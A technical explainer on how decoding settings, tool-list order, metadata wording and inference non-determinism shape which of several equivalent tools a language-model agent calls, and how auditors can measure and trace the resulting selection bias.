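# Randomness and bias in how language model agents choose tools, and how to audit the choice

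## How an agent chooses a tool

A language model agent is a program that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a weather service, an email sender or a company database. The language model inside it only produces text. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and its inputs, and ordinary software around the model reads that text and runs the tool. Because the model chooses a tool by generating text, anything that affects the text can affect the choice, including random sampling, the wording and order of the tool list, and the software that runs the model.

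Often only one tool on the list fits the request, so the agent's choice is either right or wrong. But catalogues now hold many near-duplicates. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) started with the records of 367,174 tools in five public registries and still had 639 records of tools that get the weather after removing duplicates. Tools that can all complete the same request are *equivalent tools*. There is no right answer to check the agent's choice among them against, but the agent may still send nearly all its calls to one of them because of a word in its description. An audit of tool selection tries to find out whether that happens and why.

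### From the request to the call

A user might ask an agent with a large tool catalogue, "What is the weather in Paris?" Five of the tools, A to E, are weather services, and all five cover Paris.

The catalogue of tools is usually too long to show the model in full. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). OpenAI's *Function calling* guide suggests that developers start a turn with roughly fewer than 20 tools and let the model search for the rest. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard pipeline, in which a retriever (a search component) compares the request with the tools' descriptions and passes the model a shortlist of the most relevant ones. The model can't choose a tool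 that isn't on the shortlist, even one it would have favoured, so a skew in an agent's calls may come from the search rather than the model.

Suppose all five services make the shortlist. The software then writes their *tool metadata* (each tool's name, description and parameter list) into the prompt. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* begins with a sentence saying that the model has access to tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. The model must choose based almost only on the metadata because, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude never receives the code behind a developer's tool, only its definition and the results it returns. At this point, the model can't distinguish a fast, accurate weather service from a slow, inaccurate one with the same description.

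The model may then write some reasoning before it calls a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues prompted their models to produce a short chain of thought first, while Li and colleagues switched thinking off where they could. The model generates its reasoning token by token, just as it does the call, so a chance phrase such as "B looks good for European cities" can determine the choice before it begins the call. However, in a preliminary look, Blankenstein and colleagues found that models often gave no explicit justification for the particular tool they picked.

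Finally, the model writes the call, for example the name of service B and the argument `location: "Paris"`. The application parses the call, contacts the service and sends the result back to the model in a second request. The model then either answers the user or writes another call, and the process repeats. In a long task, each result becomes part of the next prompt, so an early choice of tool can affect later ones.

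By default, the `tool_choice` parameter in both companies' interfaces lets the model decide whether to call a tool and which one. A developer can instead require the model to call some tool or force it to call a specific one. If the developer names the tool, there is no selection to audit. According to Anthropic, when a call is required, the interface starts the model's reply for it, and the model writes no explanation before the call.

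### From scores to a tool name

A *token* is typically a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the *logit*, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the *temperature*, which the software divides the logits by before sampling. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the tokens with the highest logits. Suppose the names of the five weather services begin with different tokens, whose logits are 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and that every other token's probability is negligible. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 50%, 18%, 18%, 7% and 7%. At 0.5, service A's probability rises to about 76%, and those of D and E drop to about 1% each.

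*Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token, with no random draw. The formula divides by the temperature, so it cannot be used at 0, and software conventionally treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily. *Top-k* keeps only the k most probable tokens and samples among those. *Top-p* keeps tokens in order of probability until their probabilities together reach p. With p at 0.8 and a temperature of 1, A, B and C remain in the example, and D and E cannot be chosen. The random draw uses a *seed*, the number that starts a random number generator and fixes its later draws, so the same seed with the same probabilities should give the same token. Repeatability is harder to get in practice, and *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) mentions random variation in selection rates even with the temperature at zero.

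Sneh and colleagues define a tool's chance of selection as the probability that the model generates a call to it, given the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool definitions and the user's request. The model writes the call one token at a time, and most tool names are longer than one token, so this probability is the product of the chance of the first token, the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

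Greedy decoding can therefore miss the most probable service. Suppose three of the five names begin with the token `weather` and these services have an 18% chance each, while a service whose name begins with `meteo` has 30% and one that begins with `sky` has 16%. The `meteo` service is the most probable, but greedy decoding never chooses it because it picks `weather` as the first token, which has a total probability of 54%.

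An agent's *selection distribution* is the set of probabilities with which it picks each available tool under stated conditions. The conditions have to include the request, the tool list and its order, the rest of the prompt, the model version and the decoding settings, since a change in any of them may change the distribution. If the model reasons before choosing, the distribution also averages over all the reasoning it might have written. An auditor can seldom read the distribution directly, so they usually run the request many times and record each tool's *selection share*, the fraction of runs in which the agent picked it.

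### Randomness, bias and error

An agent's tool choice can be unreliable in three ways. Randomness means that the agent picks different tools for the same request. Bias means that, on average, it favours one of several equivalent tools for reasons unrelated to usefulness. An error means that it picks a tool that cannot do the job. The three invented agents below have each answered the Paris question twenty times.

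| Agent | A | B | C | D | E | Same tool every time? | Even across tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Leaning | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No | No |

The Fixed agent would pass any test of repeatability even though it is as biased as an agent can be, while the Even agent treats every provider alike and would fail. The Even agent's counts are more uniform than real ones would usually be, since a perfectly unbiased selector chooses each provider exactly four times only about once in 300 tries. An operator who sets the Leaning agent's temperature to zero to reduce its scatter may well end up with the Fixed agent, which would raise the 60% preference for one provider to 100%.

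The bias an auditor measures also depends on what the auditor averages over. In two-tool tests of placing an order, Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the first-listed tool every time when the tools differed only in server name, tool name or description. Qwen3.7-Plus did so in every comparison, including the one that varied the parameters. The pattern held across 50 differently worded requests, but each ran only once per condition, so the tests did not measure variation between repeated runs. Because the researchers had balanced the order of the tools, each tool got about half the calls, and counting calls by tool alone would not reveal the bias toward the first position.

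An agent like that would send every call to one tool if the list order were fixed, and fixed orders are becoming more common. In July, Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind an open standard for connecting applications to tools, announced that tool lists now come in a deterministic order so that applications can reuse stored copies of the list. As a result, an agent that prefers tools at the top of the list will probably keep favoring the same tool.

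Errors need separate treatment because only tools that can do the task belong in the comparison. If service E covers only American cities, the Even agent's four calls to E are failures, and its even spread is not a strength. Bias can also cause errors. Li and colleagues gave their five models a request to send an email with a copy to a second person. Only one of two tools could send the copy, and all five models picked it in every valid trial. When the researchers renamed that tool's recipient field from `to` to `recipient_id`, three of the models picked it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called a tool that could not send the copy. Praise in a tool's description can also lead to errors. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), it raised one model's picks of a tool with too small a limit from 16% to 51%.

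An auditor has to establish that the tools are equivalent before calling a skew in the agent's choices a bias. Blankenstein and colleagues, who found bias in all seven models they measured, compare each model's choices with an equal split among the tools. This comparison works best when the tools match in speed, price and accuracy as well as in function. An agent that favours a service because it is accurately described as faster is doing what its users would want.

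### Who has reason to check

The company that deploys an agent pays for its calls and is responsible for its results. If the agent keeps choosing the slowest of five services, users wait longer on every request, but people may not notice because the answers are still correct.

An agent's choice of tool affects the revenue of any provider that charges per request. In one group of geocoding services, which turn addresses into coordinates, Blankenstein and colleagues found that some tools received up to ten times as many calls as others with the same function. Their estimate of the money involved is modest, at least $270,000 a month. It is based on RapidAPI, a marketplace for such services, which handles over 9 billion requests a month and recommends a minimum price of $0.00003 per call. It is unclear how much of that traffic comes from agents, though the share will presumably grow. Providers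 also write their own listings, as *Advertising to Agents* points out, so each has a motive to polish its wording and to check what its competitors have written.

Platforms that host tools could lose developers' trust. Developers who come to believe that agents choose tools by how they are described rather than how well they work may hard-code one service into their applications and stop using the marketplace.

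After an incident, such as an agent sending a customer's records to the wrong service, an investigator needs to find out whether the agent makes that choice rarely, perhaps one time in fifty, or nearly every time. A single rerun that ends in a different tool is not enough to settle this. Nor does it show that the agent is now safe, because the choice can vary between runs even when nothing has been fixed.

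An audit starts with the decoding settings, because they determine how much variation to expect. The auditor then finds out why identical requests still lead to different tool choices and makes sure that the log holds enough to reconstruct a choice. The auditor can then measure bias, trace its cause and look for signs that someone has manipulated the tool metadata. If an outside provider runs the model, the auditor also has to check that the provider sampled as it claims. The auditor corrects the bias last, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, shuffling the list of tools evens out a preference for the first position but not a preference for one tool's description.

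## How temperature and other decoding settings change the choice

An auditor who knows the decoding settings can estimate how much an agent's choices should vary before running it. In the simplest case, an agent has two equivalent tools whose names begin with different tokens, and the logits of those tokens are 2 and 1. The agent picks the first tool 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5 and 62% of the time at 2. The ratio between the two shares depends only on the gap between the logits and on the temperature:

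$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \exp\left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{T}\right)$$

With a gap of 1, the first tool gets about 7.4 calls for every call to the second at a temperature of 0.5, and about 1.6 at a temperature of 2. Raising the temperature brings the two shares closer but never reverses their order. It also has little effect on a strong preference. With a gap of 10, the first tool still gets more than 99% of the calls at a temperature of 2.

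An auditor also needs more runs at lower temperatures to see the second tool chosen. The chance that it never appears in twenty runs is about 8% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 87% at 0.2, so a twenty-run test at 0.2 would usually miss a tool that the agent sometimes picks.

Top-p can remove a tool completely. Suppose three tools have shares of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, and top-p is 0.9. The first two add up to 0.92, so the software drops the third and rescales the others to 0.76 and 0.24. The third tool's provider now receives no calls instead of 8 in every 100.

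Software commonly applies the temperature before the top-p cut-off, so changing the temperature can change which tools the cut-off removes. At a temperature of 0.4, the first tool's probability rises to about 94%, which exceeds 0.9 on its own, so the agent picks it every time. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are about 53%, 30% and 18%, and it takes all three tools to reach 0.9. The third tool therefore goes from no calls to about 18% of them, with top-p unchanged. An auditor who sees no calls to a tool can disable the cut-off by setting top-p to 1, then repeat the test to see whether the cut-off was responsible.

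### Temperature acts on tokens, not on tools

Most tool names have several tokens, rather than the single token assumed so far, and the software applies the temperature to each token separately. For example, an agent might have the tools `search_web`, `search_docs` and `fetch_url`, any of which could find the page the user wants. The model begins the name with `search` (probability 0.6) or `fetch` (0.4). After `search`, it continues with `web` (0.55) or `docs` (0.45), and after `fetch` the rest of the name is certain.

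At a temperature of 1, each tool's share is the product of these probabilities: 0.33 for `search_web`, 0.27 for `search_docs` and 0.40 for `fetch_url`. Greedy decoding picks `search_web` even though `fetch_url` has the largest share, for the same reason that it did not pick the `meteo` weather service earlier.

Temperatures between 0 and 1 have the same effect, but milder. At 0.5, the probability of `search` rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and that of `web` from 0.55 to 0.60. Multiplying these probabilities out gives tool shares of 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. If the temperature sharpened the distribution over tools instead, the shares would be 0.32, 0.21 and 0.47. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces calls to the agent's most popular tool, although one would expect it to increase them.

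| Temperature | `search_web` | `search_docs` | `fetch_url` | `fetch_url` if temperature acted on whole tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The most popular tool changes at a temperature of about 0.72, so two teams that tested this agent at 0.5 and at 1 would correctly name different favourites. A very high temperature evens out each choice of token, but the tools still don't get equal shares. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, their shares approach 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, because two of the tools share a first token and split its half.

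Top-p also works on tokens. With top-p at 0.58 and a temperature of 1, `search` reaches the cut-off alone, so the software discards `fetch` and with it the agent's most popular tool. Few operators would set top-p that low, but even at 0.9 the software discards any tool whose first token falls outside the top 90%.

A system can avoid the problem by giving every tool its own token. Alazraki and Rei (2024), in *Meta-Reasoning Improves Tool Use in Large Language Models*, did this for up to 13 mathematical operations by training extra tokens for Llama 3 8B. Temperature then acts directly on the tools' probabilities. Greedy decoding can still pick the wrong tool, but they found that when it did, the right one was usually among tokens with only slightly lower probabilities.

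### Reasoning before the call

When an agent reasons before it calls a tool, much of the randomness moves into the reasoning. Suppose that in 60% of runs the reasoning ends by recommending service B, and in the other 40% it ends by recommending service A. The model then follows its own recommendation 99% of the time. The probability of picking a tool is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

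$$P(\text{tool}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{tool} \mid r)$$

For service B this comes to 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 60%. Yet in nearly every run, the logged probability of the chosen tool's name would be 99%. An auditor who looked only at that number would conclude that the agent is almost deterministic, when it splits its calls about 60 to 40. In this example, about 96% of the variance in whether the agent picks B comes from differences in the reasoning.

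Lowering the temperature only for the tool's name would change almost nothing here, because the name is already close to certain. Lowering it for the whole reply makes each token of the reasoning more predictable, but it is hard to say in advance which service will be chosen more often. Greedy decoding follows a single line of reasoning, which may lead to a different service than most sampled lines do.

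Repeated runs of an agent tend to diverge early in the text, and in one set of tests a lower temperature delayed the divergence without preventing it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of software-engineering agents and recorded the first token at which two runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview, the median was the 5th token at a temperature of 1 and the 56th at 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th token at 0.6 and the 32nd at 0. In one pair of Qwen runs at temperature 0, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged, which led to different first tool calls, and only one of the runs solved the task.

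Reasoning text also helps predict the choice that follows, at least outside tool use. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, a classifier given only a numerical summary of the reasoning predicted the model's final answer with 85% accuracy. This doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the answer, since models in the same test gave the same answer without reasoning on 90% to 97% of items.

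Some of the information relevant to a tool call is present in a model before it writes anything. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models just before they began to reply. It distinguished tasks the model could solve unaided from those that needed a tool, scoring 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result concerns whether to call a tool, and the choice among equivalent tools may be settled later.

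Adding a reasoning step to learn why an agent chose a tool can change the agent's behavior considerably. In the same experiments, Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described calls that it then failed to make. Auditors should therefore leave the agent's reasoning set up as it is in production.

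### Required calls and constrained output

Requiring an agent to call some tool changes how often it picks each one in two ways. First, it rescales the probabilities. If an agent answers directly in 50% of its runs, calls A in 30% and calls B in 20%, removing the option to answer directly should raise A to 60% and B to 40%. Second, some interfaces, including Anthropic's, begin the model's reply for it, so the model can't write an explanation before it chooses. This may change which tool it prefers, and the effect is harder to predict.

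The opening words of a reply can have a large effect on whether a model calls a tool. Sun and colleagues used their classifier to choose an opening sentence for each reply, saying either that the model needed a tool or that it could solve the task directly. Tool calls fell by 38%, while accuracy fell by only 1.7%. The effect on the choice between A and B may differ in size, because these sentences were about whether to use a tool at all. Still, if an auditor requires a tool call to avoid wasting runs on direct answers, and the operator doesn't require one, the audit no longer tests the agent that users get.

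With constrained output, the software identifies the tokens that could still lead to a valid call at each step, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities. This stops the model from calling tools that don't exist, but it can also change which real tool the model is most likely to choose.

Suppose the agent has only `search_web` and `fetch_url`. The model begins with `search` 60% of the time, but half of those times it continues with `news`, and there is no `search_news` tool. Without constraints, 30% of its calls go to `search_web`, 40% go to `fetch_url` and 30% are invalid. If the application rejects the invalid calls and tries again, `fetch_url` leads by 57% to 43%. With constraints, the software allows only `web` after the model writes `search`, so all of the invalid calls become calls to `search_web`, which then leads by 60% to 40%.

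Some systems restrict the model's answer to a letter that stands for a tool. Alazraki and Rei tried this with up to four candidates and found that Llama 3 favoured the same letter in most cases. To correct for this, they tried every assignment of tools to letters, measured the average preference for each letter and subtracted the excess. Without the correction, accuracy on one set of single-step problems dropped from 66.7% to 58.3%. Letters are convenient for an auditor because each choice is a single token, but they can introduce a bias that the agent doesn't have when it writes out the tools' names.

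### What experiments have found

*What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) was one of the earlier tests of temperature in tool use, though it measured success rather than bias. The researchers ran a version of GPT-3.5 on 200 tasks at four temperatures. It completed 48.0% of them at 0.2, 49.5% at 0.6, 54.0% at 1.0 and 54.5% at 1.4. The rate at which it selected nonexistent tools rose from 1.04% to 1.93% over the same range. The researchers attributed the results to the agent trying a wider range of actions at higher temperatures. The agent could make several attempts at a task, so this variety could help it succeed. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

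The direct evidence on bias among equivalent tools also comes from GPT-3.5. When Blankenstein and colleagues raised its temperature from 0 to 2, their combined bias score, on which 0 means an even split, fell from about 0.350 to 0.285. The model still favoured much the same tools, but less heavily. Raising top-p from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the score from about 0.346 to 0.340. That drop is barely larger than the 0.005 variation in GPT-3.5's score between repeated runs in their main experiment, so it may be noise.

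A drop of less than a fifth is small compared with the two-tool example, where the favoured tool went from every call at temperature 0 to 62% of them at 2. Large gaps between logits could explain the small drop. The models in this study also wrote a short chain of thought before the call, and that reasoning could have already determined the choice. Averaging over many requests may also contribute. Suppose a model leans 60 to 40 toward A on half of the requests and 60 to 40 toward B on the rest. At temperature 0, it always picks A in the first half and B in the second, while at temperature 1 it picks a mix of both tools in each half. Each tool gets half of the calls at both temperatures, so the overall score stays the same even though the agent is much less predictable on any one request at temperature 1.

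*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found that raising the temperature had almost no effect on correct tool use by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. In 750 tasks that required a tool, the model called the right one and used its result properly 75.47% of the time at temperature 0 and 75.60% at a higher temperature, which the paper does not specify. The difference is a single task. Replies that got stuck in repetition fell from 34 to 22 per 1,000. Because each of the 750 tasks had an expected tool, these results don't show how the model would divide its calls among five weather services.

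In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a planning agent had a simulated robot arm fit objects into a cupboard, and its score rose with temperature and then fell. It scored 52.6% at temperature 0, peaked at 60.0% at 1.25, and scored 59.8% at 1.5 and 47.0% at 2. The agent generated several candidate actions, a second model scored them, and the robot carried out the best one. At temperature 0 the candidates are all alike, so scoring them cannot improve the choice. This is consistent with the 53.0% that the system reached when it generated only one candidate. An agent that acts on the first call it writes has no such filter, so there is no reason to expect it to do best at 1.25.

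Tests on newer models suggest that temperature often has little effect on average scores, though there are exceptions. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) put 1,094 factual questions to four open models, including Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS-120B, at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model. *GYROval* compared temperature 0 with vendors' recommended settings and found no significant difference in any of eleven models. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models on engineering problems, but the success rate of ministral-3, a lower-ranked model, fell from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1.

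A higher temperature can make repeated runs of an agent agree less often. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) ran clinical agents built on a Llama and a Qwen model five times on each of 50 tasks, at a lower and a higher temperature. At the higher temperature, repeated runs differed significantly more often in the steps they took, the medical orders they placed and whether they passed. Across these comparisons, there were 100 cases in which the runs diverged at only one of the two temperatures, and in 96 of them it was the higher one. In three of the four combinations of model and temperature, the median first difference came at the first action. These results are closer to tool selection than those of a factual quiz, because the runs differ in what the agent does.

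None of these newer tests measured the effect of temperature on how often a model picks each of several equivalent tools, and I'd be wary of assuming that a current model would respond to temperature as GPT-3.5 did.

### Which settings to test

An audit meant to show which tool providers get the calls has to use the operator's own settings, including top-p and any reasoning, required calls or constraints. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) took this approach and ran six models at a temperature of 1.0 because most model providers use it as the default. Each model did each of 19 tasks ten times. The tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the inputs to those tools had a similarity of 0.69. Because the study used only one temperature, its results show how much the agents varied at that setting but not how much of the variation the temperature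 caused.

Temperature 0 is useful for testing whether changing one word of a description changes the choice, because it removes most of the sampling noise and so requires far fewer runs. Soni used it for all the main results for a similar reason. But a test at temperature 0 can't measure selection shares at any other setting. A tool that leads 51 to 49 at a higher temperature can be chosen in every run at temperature 0. When tool names share tokens, the tool chosen at temperature 0 may not even be the one the agent chooses most often in production.

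Results from tests run at different decoding settings aren't directly comparable. Blankenstein and colleagues ran their main experiment at a temperature of 0.5, Soni at 0 and Yagubyan at 1.0. If one audit reports more bias than another, the auditor should check the temperatures before concluding that one model is fairer.

Testing at several temperatures can show whether a skew comes from a narrow lead or a strong preference. With two tools, no reasoning, top-p at 1 and names that differ from the first token, the temperature multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of the tools' shares should stay constant. If the favoured tool is chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 62% at 2, the value is about 1 in both cases, which is the gap between the logits. If its share were 73% at both temperatures, the value would double, showing that something other than a single choice of token affected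 the result. The check is valid only for one request at a time, because an average over many requests mixes different gaps.

An auditor who can read token probabilities may need fewer runs. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) asked a model 1,000 times at each temperature which brand it would buy, and compared its choices with the probabilities it gave each option. At a temperature of 1, the averages nearly matched, but the choices varied far more from run to run than the probabilities did. This shortcut fails for an agent that reasons first, because the probabilities at the tool's name reflect only the reasoning in that run.

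The auditor should test a range of temperatures that includes the deployed one and stops well below the point where the text becomes incoherent. The brand study's model produced nonsense above 1.8, and the robot planner did worse at 1.75 than at 0. The auditor should also use a variety of requests, because the best way to sample can differ a lot between questions, as *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) points out.

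Finally, each tool's share of the choices may stay the same across temperatures only because the model ignores the setting. According to documentation cited in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts values for temperature and top-p without an error and then ignores them. An auditor who varied the temperature on such a model might wrongly conclude from the unchanged shares that its preferences were strong.

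## Why the same request can lead to a different tool

An agent might send a request to weather service A on Monday and the same request to service B on Tuesday. The likely explanations are that the text reaching the model changed, the provider updated the model, random sampling produced a different choice, or the server rounded its calculations differently. An investigator should rule these out in that order, because the first two can switch an agent entirely from one tool to another, while rounding usually matters only when two options are almost tied.

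### Changes to the prompt and tool list

The user's message is only a small part of the model's input. The prompt may also contain the date, earlier turns of the conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and a shortlist of tools that the search component fills differently from day to day. A tool's provider can also edit its description without telling the operator. Blankenstein and colleagues found that rewording or restructuring the system prompt changed which tools their models favoured, and that which tools were on the list mattered more than how many. If an agent always takes the first-listed tool, reordering the list is enough to change its choice.

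To check for this, the investigator compares the decoding settings and the full text of both requests, including the tool definitions. If only the user's message survives, the investigator can't confirm or rule out this explanation. Rerunning the request won't help, because the rerun uses today's prompt.

In a task with several steps, the comparison between two runs should stop at the first call that differs. After that point the runs contain different tool results, so later differences may follow from the first. Tool results can also differ when the calls are identical, for example when a weather service gives a new forecast each day.

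### Updates to the model

Blankenstein and colleagues ran into an unannounced model update while measuring bias. For some groups of tools, DeepSeek's selection shares varied unusually widely between repeats of the experiment, but the wide variation disappeared when they reran it with the same configuration. They had been calling `deepseek-chat`, a name that always points to DeepSeek's latest model, and one of the runs had taken place after an update. They based their published results on a new set of runs from a single model.

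The researchers noticed the problem because they had repeated the whole experiment. A single long run spanning the update would have averaged the two models' choices. If the old model picked service A 80% of the time and the new one 20%, and each handled half the requests, A's share would be 50%. In a two-tool comparison, that looks unbiased even though both models were strongly biased.

Using a dated model version, where the provider offers one, makes it less likely that the model will change during an experiment. Running the same small set of requests at the start and end can reveal a change. If an agent picks tool A in 16 of 20 runs at the start and 4 of 20 at the end, something has changed. A drop from 11 to 9 could easily be chance.

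### Sampling and seeds

At any temperature above 0, sampling alone can explain why two runs differ. The chance that two independent runs pick different tools is one minus the sum of the squared selection probabilities. For an agent that splits its calls 73% to 27% between two tools, this is about 39%, so it is unsurprising for a single pair of runs to differ. The investigator can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, or hold it constant by fixing the seed, but only if the provider supports these settings.

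Support for seed and temperature settings varies between providers and models. Soni set the seed to 42 wherever an interface accepted one, but Anthropic's did not, so the Claude runs relied on temperature 0 alone. OpenAI's o1 had no temperature parameter, which is one reason Yagubyan left it out of the main results. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted a temperature but ignored it.

Before relying on any of these settings, an auditor should check the provider's current reference to see whether the exact model accepts a temperature and a seed, and whether the interface returns log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) and a version identifier. To test whether the seed works, the auditor can send one request twenty times with the same seed and twenty times with different seeds, all at a temperature of 1. If the first group varies as much as the second, the seed has no effect.

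A working seed can still fail to reproduce a choice on a busy server. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a *batch*, and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard sampling function is not repeatable under those conditions. The paper describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, solved this by calculating the random numbers from the seed with a fixed formula. The same seed and logits then always give the same token, but the logits themselves may change.

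### Why temperature 0 can still give different answers

Computers store most numbers in a language model with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders.

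A common explanation for varying answers is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. He showed that this is not what usually happens when a language model generates text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. The variation comes from the size of the batch, which affects the logits as follows:

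1. The number of requests that reach the server at about the same time determines how many it processes together.
2. The software divides the work among the cores according to the batch size. With a large batch, one core can add up a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts.
3. Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.
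4. The rounding differences carry through the model's layers and slightly change the logits.
5. If two tokens have almost equal logits, the change can put the other one ahead, and greedy decoding picks it.

The same batch would give the same result again, and other users' text does not leak into the answer. But users can't see or control how busy the server is, so the variation in answers seems random to them. The way the server divides up a single request can have a similar effect, for example when it reuses stored calculations for the start of a prompt. This reuse is attractive for agents because they often send the same long tool list many times.

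To test the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When He changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same.

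The 80 answers are good evidence that temperature 0 does not guarantee identical text, but the test involved no tools. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes treating two results as equivalent if they match in every property that the next step of the process uses. In an audit of tool selection, those properties are the tool's name and any arguments that affect the result. Eighty differently worded replies that all call service A with the same arguments would count as one choice.

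The two Qwen runs described earlier are direct evidence that an agent's first tool call can change at temperature 0. They are a single example, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Near ties between tools

Rounding has the largest effect on a token's probability when the model is undecided. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions 50 times alongside different numbers of other questions and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of them varied by less than 0.01% between runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large variations occurred at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 (0.2 to 0.8 elsewhere in the paper), while probabilities near 0 and 1 varied very little.

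The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax formula. With two tokens and a temperature of 1, a small change in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability $p$ by approximately

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta(z_1-z_2)$$

If the gap grows by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to about 52.5%, while a probability of 99% rises only to about 99.1%.

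Fu and colleagues found similar variation in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and on four types of processor, and larger batches increased it. They ran each model on only one processor at a time. Large commercial models often run on several, and combining results from different processors could add more variation.

A model may give nearly equal logits to tools that do the same job, but it doesn't always. In Blankenstein and colleagues' experiments, all the models heavily favored one geocoding service but spread their choices more evenly among language-identification services. When no service clearly dominated in these experiments, the models relied more on list position. A preference for the first position can give the tool listed first a clear lead where there would otherwise have been a tie.

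If the interface returns log probabilities, the auditor can look directly for near ties at the first token where the tools' names differ. If the probabilities there are 51% and 48%, a slight change in rounding could switch the tool at temperature 0, but if they are 97% and 2%, a switch is very unlikely. Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run's token probabilities may be enough to estimate this sensitivity. If the agent reasons before choosing a tool, the near tie may be in the reasoning instead.

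At a near tie, temperature 0 (greedy decoding) can be less repeatable than sampling with a fixed seed. Suppose service A's probability is 50% in one run and 52% in the next, and the software picks A when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. With the same random number in both runs, the choice changes only if the number lies between 0.50 and 0.52, which happens 2% of the time. Greedy decoding switches whenever a different tool becomes the most probable, which could happen much more often if the two tools are about equally likely. However, seeded sampling carries a small risk of a different result at every token where the probability is spread over several options, while greedy decoding carries that risk only at near ties.

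Rounding is hardly noticeable when the temperature is above 0 and the seed isn't fixed. If A's probability varies slightly around 50% as the load changes, A's share over many runs is still about 50%. Rounding therefore matters mainly to someone trying to reproduce a particular choice, and much less to an auditor measuring shares.

The longer a reply is, the more chances rounding has to change its text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server that batched them with other traffic. The two versions of a reply typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, most diverged almost immediately. A tool call at the start of a reply is therefore less likely to change than one that follows a long chain of reasoning.

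### How consistent agents are with sampling on

Yagubyan's study of six models collected 1,140 traces (records of an agent's tool calls) at a temperature of 1 and did not separate the effects of sampling from those of rounding. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input, so changes in outside services did not affect the traces.

The study measures agreement on the choice of tools by *tool sequence similarity*. For two runs, the researcher counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one list of tool names into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1. The score for a task is the average over all pairs of its $N$ runs:

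$$\text{TSS} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{j<k}\left(1-\frac{d(s_j,s_k)}{\max(|s_j|,|s_k|)}\right)$$

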